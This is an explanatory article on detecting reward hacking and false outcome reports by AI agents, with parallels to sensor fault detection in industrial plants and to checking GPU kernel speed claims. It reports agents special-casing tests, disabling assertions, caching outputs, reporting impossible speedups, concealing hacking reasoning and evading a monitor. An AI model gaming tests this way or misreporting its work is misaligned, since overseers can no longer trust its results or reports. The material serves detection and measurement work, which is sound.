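# Detecting reward hacking and falsified outcome reports by AI agents

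## What a detector of gaming and false reports has to tell apart

Reward hacking, often called gaming, is behaviour that earns an AI system a high reward or score by exploiting the scoring method, without achieving what the score is meant to measure. A false report is a statement or instrument reading that contradicts the evidence of what the system achieved. The two faults are distinct but often occur together. A detector is any procedure that examines a piece of work, or the record of how it was produced, and flags suspected reward hacking or false reporting.

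An agent is a system that acts in an environment over many steps and observes the results. Some agents are small programs that learn to steer a simulated car, and others are language models that run commands and edit files. Suppose someone asks a language model agent to repair a program that misreads dates. Its environment is a copy of the program's files and a command line. The agent reads the code, changes it, tries it out and eventually stops with a closing message. Forty tests then run on the changed program, and the share that passes is the score. If this happens during training, the score is also the reward, the number the agent learns to increase.

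The owner of the program wants it to read dates correctly, including dates that none of the forty tests cover. The test score is a proxy, a quantity that people measure and reward in place of the outcome they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence.

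She also has to rely on outcome reports, meaning any statement or reading about what the agent achieved. The agent's closing message ("Fixed, all tests pass") is an outcome report, and so is the test result, because it comes from files on a machine where the agent can write. Both are separate from the outcome itself. The AI developer Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a booking agent that finishes by telling the customer the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

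A run can end in an honest success, an honest failure, a gamed score or a false report. A gamed score and a false report can also occur together, so there are more than four possible outcomes.

| What happened | Program repaired? | Tests pass? | Closing message true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest failure | no | no | yes |
| Gamed score, openly admitted | no | yes | yes |
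| Gamed score, presented as a repair | no | yes | no |
| Failure presented as success | no | no | no |
| Real repair, with invented checks | yes | yes | no |

In the openly admitted case, the agent cannot find the bug, so it adds lines that return the right answer for exactly the forty dates in the tests, and says so in its message. The score is worthless, but the agent has misled nobody who reads the message. In the last row, the agent repairs the program properly but says it tested the fix on last year's customer records, which it never opened. A check on the code alone would pass this run, and a check for false statements in the message would pass the first one.

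What counts as gaming depends partly on the definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, includes under-investment in qualities that nobody measures, such as readable code, and stresses that this can happen without a malicious agent. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism, and uses "specification gaming" for the broader set of cases in which an agent satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its point. Gaming can also be hard to distinguish from ingenuity. In a flight-booking test described by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the run as a failure, although the customer would have got a better deal.

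### Exploiting a score and altering it

The agent with the forty special cases exploited gaps in the tests without changing them. It could instead have deleted the checks from the test file. That would have been reward tampering, which means interfering with the reward itself or with the information that feeds into it.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put the distinction into symbols. Write $S_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$, and $\Theta$ for the settings of a reward function $R$. The agent receives the observed reward, while the designer cares about the intended reward:

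$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

Here $\Theta_t$ denotes the reward function's settings at step $t$, and $\Theta_*$ denotes the settings the designer intends. A standard learning agent maximises the sum of the observed rewards. If the settings are wrong from the start, the agent can gain reward by steering towards states that the function overvalues, which is gaming without tampering. If its actions change $\Theta_t$ in ways the designer assumed would not happen, it has tampered with the reward function. A reward function rarely has access to the whole state. It works from an observation $O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ determines how the observation depends on the state. An agent that alters $\Theta^O_t$ has tampered with the function's input.

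Their running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One floor tile sets the reward for diamonds and another sets the reward for rocks, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by setting both to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area. In another version, the agent can cover part of its own view with images of diamonds and then walk to the goal area, which earns the maximum reward without moving any real diamonds.

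In the date program, deleting checks from the test file is tampering with the reward function. If the tests read a log of converted dates and the agent writes that log by hand, it has tampered with the input. Everitt and colleagues point out that tampering depends on which part of the environment someone has designated as the reward function and which conditions the user expected to hold, so the actions alone don't establish it. For example, editing the test file is tampering if the owner meant the tests to stay fixed, but not if she asked for new tests.

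Fixing a flawed proxy requires a better proxy, while stopping tampering requires protecting the grader. For instance, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified typically restores its test files before scoring, according to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Published counts often mix the two problems. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists an agent that commented out test assertions under "grader gaming", although the agent altered the grader.

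Restricting an agent's access gives limited protection when the feedback passes through the same environment the agent acts in. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a simulated room where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's reward and the agent can push the blocks. The researchers could still compute the true reward because they controlled the simulator. The owner of the date program can't do that, so her detector must compare one imperfect reading with another.

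### A contradiction is easier to establish than an intention

An agent's report that "all tests pass" can be false because of an honest mistake, such as running the tests in the wrong folder or before its last edit. The narrower term "falsified" applies when the agent made or altered a report despite having evidence against it, for example when the record of the run shows three failures and the agent reports none in its closing message.

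Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by distinguishing what a model states, what it believes, and what is true. Honesty depends on whether the statement agrees with the belief, and accuracy on whether the belief agrees with the truth. By this standard, the agent in the wrong folder was honest but inaccurate. Belief is hard to establish. Ren and colleagues take it to be the answer a model gives when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that the answer agrees with its responses to related questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

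Even the answer a model gives without pressure may be the wrong standard for judging whether it is lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They conclude that the prompt probably changed what the model believed, in which case its false answers were sincere. Role-play causes a similar problem, since a model that speaks as a fictional secret agent may not be trying to deceive anyone.

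Intention is even harder to establish. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals, on which a stick insect deceives by its shape, an opossum by reflex, and a poker player strategically, because of what she expects her opponent to believe. They apply the scale to a model from earlier research that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. That may be a plan to get past the monitor or just a habit, and the summaries look the same either way. To tell which it is, researchers have to rerun the model in altered situations, change what it has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, which someone checking a single finished job can seldom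 do.

Most detectors therefore only look for a contradiction, either between the agent's message and the log or between a score and an independent check. NIST's *Background* to CAISI's work on cheating explicitly defends this choice, arguing that violating the evaluator's intent spoils a measurement whatever the model intended or understood. That seems right for measurement, but it is less helpful to an owner deciding whether to give the same agent a bigger job. NIST grants that a model's willingness to break the spirit of its instructions is a separate and important issue.

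### Where the evidence can come from

A detector can get some evidence without the agent's cooperation. If the test suite takes nine minutes on the fastest machine available, an agent that claims to have run it in forty seconds has not done so. A limit that no honest outcome can pass is called a feasibility bound. A softer check predicts the reading and examines the difference between the predicted and actual values, called the residual, as engineers do with sensors in industrial plants. Both checks depend on a correct description of the environment, and neither catches a false claim that stays within plausible limits.

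An end-state check inspects the environment after the agent has finished. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, checks the site's own records to confirm that an order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared. This is strong evidence for outcomes that leave a definite trace. It is weaker evidence that a repaired program works, because the program also has to handle inputs it hasn't received yet. A held-out test, which the agent could neither see nor edit, is better for that. For example, a program that special-cases the forty dates in the visible tests will fail when a held-out test uses a different date. Held-out tests can also contain mistakes. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, whose graders required a script at a file path that the instructions never gave, so sound work could fail.

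The transcript is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool result. The software around the model records the tool results, so a reviewer can check a claim to have run the tests against the commands that were actually run. Transcripts are long, and CAISI, a center within NIST, used language models to review them. It found that these reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until they were also given the intended solution to each task.

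Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text (the chain of thought) sometimes openly describes a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces passages in which OpenAI models, during training, work out how to satisfy a test without doing the task, one of them ending with "Let's hack." But Thaman found an explicit rationale in the reasoning for only 72% of reward-hacking episodes, and the rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Rogero also cites research in which penalising such thoughts during training led models to hide them and keep hacking.

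A detector can also use the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained small language models on varying mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They then fitted simple classifiers to the activations of the purely ordinary and purely hacking versions, and averaged the classifiers' estimates over each answer. On the versions trained with some hacking data, F1 scores (a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect) ran from 0.76 to 0.96. This is encouraging because the classifiers had not been fitted to the mixed versions. However, the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, which could themselves be wrong. Related methods detect tampered measurements from the activations of a model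 that predicts those measurements.

### How often the flags are right

The false alarm rate of a detector is the share of honest cases that it flags. Its miss rate is the share of gamed or falsely reported cases that it fails to flag. Someone with a pile of flagged runs on her desk wants a further number, the share of those flags that are right, which is the detector's precision. With $p$ for the share of runs that are gamed, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate,

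$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs and game 200 of them (2%). A detector catches 95% of the gamed runs and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 honest ones. It flags 190 gamed runs and 294 honest runs, so about 39% of its 484 flags are correct.

A rate of 2% is not far-fetched. When Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old evaluation logs, the share in which an agent succeeded by cheating was 0.3% on one cybersecurity benchmark and 4.8% on another. Rates also differ a great deal between models. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison on Thaman's benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling with further training by reinforcement, in 13.9%. At the far end, Rogero reports a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version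 of a benchmark, MirrorCode. The same imaginary detector, with its error rates unchanged, would fare like this:

| Share of runs gamed | Catches | False alarms | Precision | Gamed share of unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 57 | 298 | 16% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 190 | 294 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 13.9% | about 1,320 | 258 | 84% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 7,600 | 60 | 99% | 17% |

When gaming is rare, a detector's flags are mostly wrong, and when gaming is common, its findings of no gaming become unreliable. A precision figure from one setting therefore does not carry over to another. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Reward Hacking Detection* cites a study by Shihab, Akter and Sharma whose detectors reached 78.4% precision and missed 18.3% of cases across 15 simulated environments. That precision would drop among agents that gamed less often, even if the detectors worked equally well. They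 might not, since a different agent may game in ways that are harder to detect.

At a 2% base rate, a detector that missed nothing would still have a precision of only 40%. Halving the false alarms would raise precision to 56%, and reaching 90% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. CAISI instead accepted more false alarms while it developed its reviewers, and NIST recommends starting with "overzealous" ones because people can weed out false alarms later but never see what the reviewers missed. In the example, this means reading 484 transcripts instead of 10,000, which is tolerable if a false accusation does no harm beyond taking up a reader's time. Measuring the miss rate, however, requires knowing what happened in the unflagged runs, and the Turing Institute warns that independent verification may take as much effort as the original task. Hamin and Edelman label their percentages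 as lower bounds.

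## Industrial plants: testing sensor readings against a model of the process

Control engineers often have to decide whether to trust a sensor. A standard approach, called model-based fault detection, is to predict the sensor's reading from other measurements and a model of the process (the checking model), and to raise an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. Engineers first used this method to detect sensors that break or drift, and researchers have since applied it to readings that somebody alters on purpose. Because the mathematics is explicit, one can calculate how far a reading must be falsified before the alarm sounds, and how that amount grows when the checking model is poor.

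### From a prediction to an alarm

For example, a water tank with straight sides and a floor area of 1 m² might have a flow meter on the inlet, another on the outlet, and a gauge that reports the level once a second. If 15 litres a second flow in and 10 flow out, the level should rise by 0.5 cm each second, so a level of 150 cm a second ago should now be 150.5 cm. If the gauge reads 160.5 cm, the residual (the reading minus the prediction) is 10 cm.

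Most plants have many quantities to track and many sensors. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, use the standard linear state-space model for such a system:

$$x_{k+1} = Fx_k + Gu_k + v_k \qquad\qquad y_k = Cx_k + \eta_k$$

The state $x_k$ holds the true values at step $k$, $u_k$ holds the known inputs, and $y_k$ holds the sensor readings. The matrix $F$ describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, $G$ how the inputs affect it, and $C$ what the sensors measure. The disturbances $v_k$ and sensor errors $\eta_k$ are random noise with an average of zero and covariances $R_1$ and $R_2$, respectively. A covariance is a table of how much each quantity varies and how much the quantities vary together. In the tank, $x$ is the level, $u$ is the net inflow, $F$ and $C$ are both 1, and $G$ converts litres into centimetres.

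Nobody knows the true state, so the prediction has to start from an estimate. The usual tool for this is the Kalman filter, which repeats three steps:

$$\text{Predict:}\quad \hat{x}_{k|k-1} = F\hat{x}_{k-1} + Gu_{k-1}, \qquad P_{k|k-1} = FP_{k-1}F' + R_1$$

$$\text{Compare:}\quad r_k = y_k - C\hat{x}_{k|k-1}, \qquad S_k = CP_{k|k-1}C' + R_2$$

$$\text{Correct:}\quad K_k = P_{k|k-1}C'S_k^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_{k|k-1} + K_kr_k, \qquad P_k = (I-K_kC)P_{k|k-1}$$

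The first step moves the old estimate and its uncertainty, $P$, forward in time. The second step forms the residual $r_k$ and computes its expected covariance, $S_k$. The third step moves the estimate part of the way towards the new reading, and the gain $K_k$ sets how far. The gain is small when the sensor is noisy and the model is good. Suppose the tank's gauge has a typical error of 1.8 cm and errors in the flow measurements add 0.4 cm a second. The filter then settles on a gain of 0.2, so each update moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the new reading, and the residual has a standard deviation of 2 cm.

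A residual of 5 cm would be alarming from a precise gauge and ordinary from a crude one. The test therefore scales the residual by its expected spread:

$$z_k = r_k'\,S^{-1}r_k$$

With one sensor, $z$ is the squared residual divided by its variance. With several, $S^{-1}$ also allows for residuals that normally rise and fall together. If the model is right and the readings from all $m$ sensors are honest, $z$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of $m$ squared independent standard normal variables. An engineer picks a false alarm rate and looks up the threshold that honest readings exceed that often. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63 with one sensor, 9.21 with two and 15.09 with five.

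For the tank, a threshold of 6.63 means a limit of $2\sqrt{6.63}$, or 5.15 cm, in either direction. Without noise, a reading that is false by 10 cm gives $z = 25$ and fails the test, while one that is false by 4 cm gives $z = 4$ and passes. With noise, the test would miss the 10 cm falsehood in less than 1% of readings and catch the 4 cm falsehood in about 28%.

At one reading a second, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 36 alarms an hour even when the gauge is accurate. If the gauge fails once a year, its operators will see about 315,000 false alarms between failures. Cutting these to one a day would mean raising the limit to about 8.8 cm, and more false readings that are only slightly off would then go undetected.

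The Kalman filter is one kind of observer, an estimator that runs alongside the process and corrects itself with each reading. The parity-space approach combines a few successive readings and inputs so that the unknown state cancels out and doesn't need to be estimated, leaving a quantity that should be close to zero. In the tank, this could be the change between two readings minus the net inflow over the same period. Set-membership methods assume that the noise has firm limits instead of following a bell curve, and raise an alarm when no state could have produced the readings with noise inside those limits. They give no false alarms as long as the assumed limits hold.

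### Allowing for a poor model

Suppose the tank's flow meters wear out, and the residuals of unfalsified readings now have a standard deviation of 4 cm. With the old limit of 5.15 cm, about 20% of unfalsified readings would trigger an alarm, or roughly 700 an hour. Setting the test's standard deviation to 4 cm restores the 1% false alarm rate but raises the limit to 10.3 cm. The reading that was false by 10 cm now gives $z = 6.25$, and the test misses it slightly more than half the time, up from less than 1% before the meters wore out.

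Model error is less serious when it only widens the spread than when it runs in a consistent direction. Learned models can have consistent errors, which may cancel out part of a falsehood.

Many real processes also don't obey linear equations. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test to nonlinear processes, replacing $F$ and $C$ with curved functions. It uses a variant of the Kalman filter that passes a small set of sample points through those functions and measures the spread of the outputs. The residuals then follow a bell curve only approximately, so the false alarm rate is approximate too.

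### Adding up residuals over time

A falsehood too small to show up in one reading may show up in many. The simplest way to use this is to add up $z$ over the last $J$ readings and raise an alarm when

$$\sum_{k=\tau-J+1}^{\tau} z_k > \alpha_J$$

where $\tau$ is the current step and $\alpha_J$ is the new threshold. The Kalman filter's residuals are independent of one another when the model is right, so for one sensor the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $J$ degrees of freedom. Over ten readings of an honest tank the sum averages 10, and it exceeds 23.2 in 1% of cases. A falsehood of 4 cm that persists, with the whole 4 cm appearing in each residual, adds 4 to every $z$ and brings the average sum to 50. The windowed test would almost always catch it.

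But the full 4 cm stays in the residual only if the prediction does not depend on the reported level. The Kalman filter's prediction partly depends on it. The first false reading moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the false level, so only 3.2 cm remains in the second residual, 2.6 cm in the third, and so on. If the prediction is the last reported level plus the net inflow, the 4 cm appears in the first residual and is absent from later ones. The table shows how much of the 4 cm remains in the residual for each of the three kinds of prediction, assuming the same 2 cm spread for all of them.

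| What the prediction starts from | 1st reading | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Average sum of $z$ over ten readings (limit 23.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A level that does not depend on the gauge | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm | 50 |
| The Kalman filter's estimate, with a gain of 0.2 | 4 cm | 3.2 cm | 1.6 cm | 0.5 cm | 21 |
| The last reported level | 4 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

A longer window does not help in the second and third rows, since by then there is little or nothing left to add up. Those cases need information from a source other than the gauge. An operator could measure the level by hand once and calculate later levels from the measured flows, but the errors in the flow measurements would accumulate. If each second's error has a standard deviation of 0.4 cm, the calculated level would have a standard deviation of 4 cm after 100 seconds and 24 cm after an hour. The operator would have to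 measure the level again every minute or two, or the tank would need a second gauge.

Another common test, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), has no fixed window. One version keeps a running total $g_k = \max(0,\; g_{k-1} + z_k - b)$ and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With $b = 2$, the total keeps returning to zero when the tank's readings are genuine, because their $z$ averages 1. A persistent 4 cm falsification that remained fully visible would raise the total by about 3 a second.

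Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay (2020), in *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack*, study when to raise an alarm so that the average delay is short and the probability of a false alarm stays within a set limit. Their best rule is to keep updating the probability that the falsification has begun and to raise the alarm when that probability crosses a threshold. In their simulations, even a simplified version with a constant threshold did much better than competing detectors. However, the rule requires the defender to know the mathematical form the falsification takes, or at least a list of possible forms, while the ordinary chi-squared test needs only a description of honest operation.

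### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 52 m tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom and could not measure liquid levels above about 2.7 m. The account that follows comes from the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

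The night crew filled the bottom of the tower until the transmitter read 99%, which should have meant 2.7 m, but the liquid stood at about 4 m. When the day crew resumed at 9:51, the valve that let liquid out of the bottom was shut because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. At 10:10, 20,000 barrels a day were flowing in. The control system showed 4,100 flowing out, but the CSB concluded that probably nothing was. Over the next three hours, the level reading fell from 97% to 78% while the liquid rose to 48 m. At 1:14 it spilled over the top into a pipe, the relief valves opened, and flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack elsewhere in the unit. The vapour exploded six minutes later, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

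The displayed flows and level were inconsistent for most of that time. Even by the displayed flows, including the false outflow, the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day. In a vessel 3.8 m across, that raises the level by about 9 m an hour, ignoring the equipment inside the tower and the expansion of the liquid as it warmed. The third column shows the levels predicted by starting from the 2.7 m displayed at 9:51 and holding the displayed flows constant.

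| Time | Level on the display | Level predicted from the displayed flows | Level the CSB calculated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (2.6 m) | 16 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% (2.6 m) | 21 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% (2.4 m) | 29 m | 43 m |

The predictions are too low because they use a false outflow and a false starting level. Even so, by 11:16, two hours before the explosion, the residual was already about 13 m on an instrument with a span of 1.5 m, so it would have triggered an alarm at almost any threshold.

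Nobody made the comparison. The control system displayed the flows into and out of the unit on separate screens and did not calculate a material balance, a running account of what has entered and left. The written startup procedure did not require one or explain how to calculate it. This was a known weakness. CSB investigators point to explosions in 1994 at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, where the control system also lacked a material balance. The British safety regulator afterwards recommended that such systems display one where appropriate.

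The operator at the control board had an informal model of the process, based on experience. In earlier startups the level had dropped as the tower heated up, so he expected it to drop this time, and the false reading fell as he expected. The tower also had a second high-level alarm, independent of the transmitter, which should have sounded at 2.4 m. It had failed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had gone down. The transmitter's own alarm had been on since 3:09 in the morning, which was not unusual, because the level had passed that alarm's set point 65 times in the last 19 startups. A sight glass for viewing the liquid directly had been too dirty to read for several years.

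The level reading was false because the instrument was wrongly calibrated, so it was not falsified in the sense used for agents. Some of the paperwork is harder to excuse. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians that there was no time to finish checking the alarms, yet a supervisor's initials mark that step as complete in the startup procedure.

A material balance on the screen might not have been enough to prevent the accident. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in 2025, also attributes the accident to budget cuts and fatigue, and reports that some employees in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. On the day of the accident, one operator was running three units from one control board, and someone in that position could have overlooked a fourth warning too.

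### Readings that agree with the model

A residual test detects only disagreement between a reading and the model's prediction, so it misses a false reading that matches the prediction, however far that reading is from the truth. Tightening the threshold does not help, because the test would flag genuine readings first. The board operator expected the level to fall and so missed a false reading that showed it falling, although nobody had intended to deceive. Deliberate falsification makes the problem worse, because a person who knows the model also knows what it predicts.

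Some control engineers accept that some false readings will pass and calculate how much harm they could do. Murguia and Ruths assume the worst case, in which an attacker knows the whole system, including the detector, and can alter every sensor. They ask how far the estimated state could drift from the true one while the alarm rate stayed at its ordinary level. The exact set of possible errors is too hard to compute, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere containing every error $e$ that satisfies $e'\mathcal{P}e \le 1$ for a matrix $\mathcal{P}$ that their method finds. Random noise has no maximum, so the guarantee holds only for noise up to a limit, which the engineer sets by choosing the probability that the noise stays within it.

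They also redesign the observer's gain to make the ellipsoid as small as possible. The first row of the earlier table is an extreme case, because an observer with zero gain ignores the gauge, so its estimate can be neither shifted by false readings nor corrected by true ones. The calculation requires a stable process, in which old errors fade by themselves and the hidden error has a limit. Many plants don't meet this condition, and in an unstable process the hidden error can grow indefinitely. The water tank is on the boundary between stable and unstable, because an error in its estimated level neither grows nor fades, and Murguia and Ruths exclude such cases from their bounds.

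A single bound calculated in advance may not suit a plant whose operating conditions keep changing. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks*, recalculate the danger while the plant is running. Their monitor predicts the plant's future states, surrounds each one with the region that undetected false readings could be concealing, and checks whether that region includes any unsafe condition, such as excessive pressure. If it does, the monitor gives operators an early warning and estimates how soon harm could occur and how severe it could be. The monitor does the heavy computation beforehand, so each check finishes before the next reading arrives.

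Azzam and colleagues tested this on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The monitor warned of slow falsifications before they could cause damage, whereas older monitors, which measure how close the estimated state is to danger, were misleading because the estimate was wrong. A warning means that a false reading could now do damage before the residual test raised an alarm. It is not evidence that any reading is false, but it might persuade operators to send someone to look at the equipment. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear systems and weight each unsafe region by the expected loss, using an automated warehouse as their example. All of these results come from calculation and simulation, and a bound derived from a bad model would be wrong.

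Independent sensors address the problem more directly because the suspect sensor cannot affect their readings. Gupta and colleagues show that if a few sensors are known to be safe, the kind of falsification they study changes the statistical pattern of the residuals, even though it can leave the pattern intact when there is only one sensor. However, the independent sensors have to be maintained. At Texas City, both independent checks on the level were out of order, and the broken alarm probably did more harm than a missing one would have.

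Another defence disguises the readings on their way to the control room. In *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016), Miao, Zhu and colleagues have the sensors multiply their readings by a secret matrix before sending them, and the receiver reverses the multiplication. The reversal also alters any false data added along the way, so under certain conditions even data designed to fit the model produces a larger residual. The method doesn't lengthen the messages, and it uses fewer resources than encrypting every reading. An attacker with enough data could gradually estimate the matrix, so Miao and colleagues change it from time to time.

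In watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the detector looks for the effect of that signal in the sensor readings. This can expose a replayed recording, because an old recording will not contain the new signal. But Miao and colleagues prove that for a linear process with a Kalman filter and a chi-squared test, no such signal makes it easier to detect false sensor data from someone who knows the model.

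The coding scheme works only if the reading is true when the sensor encodes it. At Texas City the instrument itself was faulty, so the false 78% reading would have reached the control room intact even with a code. Similarly, a signature or a code could prove that nobody had altered an AI agent's closing message after the agent wrote it, but not that the work it describes took place.

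## GPU programs: testing claimed speeds against hardware limits

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the computation in modern AI. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard AI software library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The system generated many versions of each kernel, kept the best and combined them into new ones, so a version with a falsely fast time had an advantage over accurately timed ones.

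Outsiders tried the system and could not reproduce the gains. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user on X measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code. Within days Sakana published a correction, quoted by Halfacree, which said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, and that it could exploit the tasks in other ways too. The company apologised and promised to revise its results. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, summarising a Nikkei Asia article, reports that Ha put the real improvement closer to 10% to 100%. Sakana had known about the risk, because it had already thrown out some early results in which the system reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

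A later review found an average speedup near the bottom of Ha's range. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, searched Sakana's public archive for solutions to 59 problems from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. They rejected apparent cheats and kernels that only called existing library routines, and found an acceptable kernel for 52 of the problems. These kernels averaged 1.13 times the speed of PyTorch, using the geometric mean so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. Hari and colleagues did not run the kernels, so the figure relies on Sakana's timings.

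### The shortest time the hardware allows

Some false claims can be refuted without running anything. A GPU has a maximum rate at which it can move data to and from its memory, called its bandwidth, and a maximum rate at which it can do arithmetic. It can do both at once, so whichever takes longer sets the shortest possible time:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{data moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

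Engineers call this limit the "speed of light". No program that does all the required work can run faster, so checking a claimed speed against it requires no statistical threshold, only a small allowance for timing errors.

Suppose a kernel has to move 3 GB of data on a GPU with a memory bandwidth of 3 TB/s, and the arithmetic takes less time than moving the data. The kernel needs at least 1 ms. A reported time of 0.4 ms must be false, because it would require a bandwidth of 7.5 TB/s. If the PyTorch version takes 6 ms, the largest possible speedup is 6-fold. A reported time of 1.3 ms, or a 4.6-fold speedup, is possible, but the agent might have achieved it by skipping half the work in a kernel that would otherwise take 2.6 ms, or by altering the timer.

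Other kernels do a lot of arithmetic on little data. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes about 1.1 trillion operations but moves only 0.8 GB of data, if each number takes up 4 bytes. At 3 TB/s, moving the data takes 0.27 ms. At 60 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic takes 18 ms, so the limit is 18 ms.

The size of a speedup means little without a hardware limit to compare it with. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write three kernels used in large language models. In early runs on one kernel, the agents sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000-fold. The test kept its inputs at the same memory addresses on every repetition, so the agents' kernel stored its first answer and returned it whenever it saw the same address. On another kernel, however, the agents reached a 1,101-fold speedup that appears to be genuine.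 That kernel picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens (pieces of text) from a sequence. If the sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, the answer is all of them, so the kernel can skip the scoring that the PyTorch version still does.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a 374-fold speedup on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test contained no negative numbers, so the model's kernel returned the input unchanged. A kernel that actually computes ReLU has to read every number and write every result. PyTorch's version does little more than that, so a real speedup of that size isn't possible.

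Speedups also depend on how good the baseline is. Zhang and colleagues turned on a single PyTorch setting that enables fast arithmetic units, and added tests with different input values. GPT-5.5's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The fairer baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, and the extra tests alone 11.6%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from a slow baseline, which is a fault in the proxy even when no kernel cheats.

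### A benchmark built around the limit

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) includes the hardware limit in its score. Nvidia released the benchmark in March 2026 for its B200 GPU, with 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. A program called SOLAR calculates the limit for each problem by tracing its PyTorch version and counting the operations and the data. One problem, from a model called Jamba, involves about 126 MB of data, which the B200 could move in 0.016 ms at its bandwidth of 8 TB/s. The arithmetic takes longer, so SOLAR puts the limit at 0.06 ms.

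If $T_k$ is the kernel's time and $T_b$ is the time of a good existing solution, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{T_k-T_{\min}}{T_b-T_{\min}}}$$

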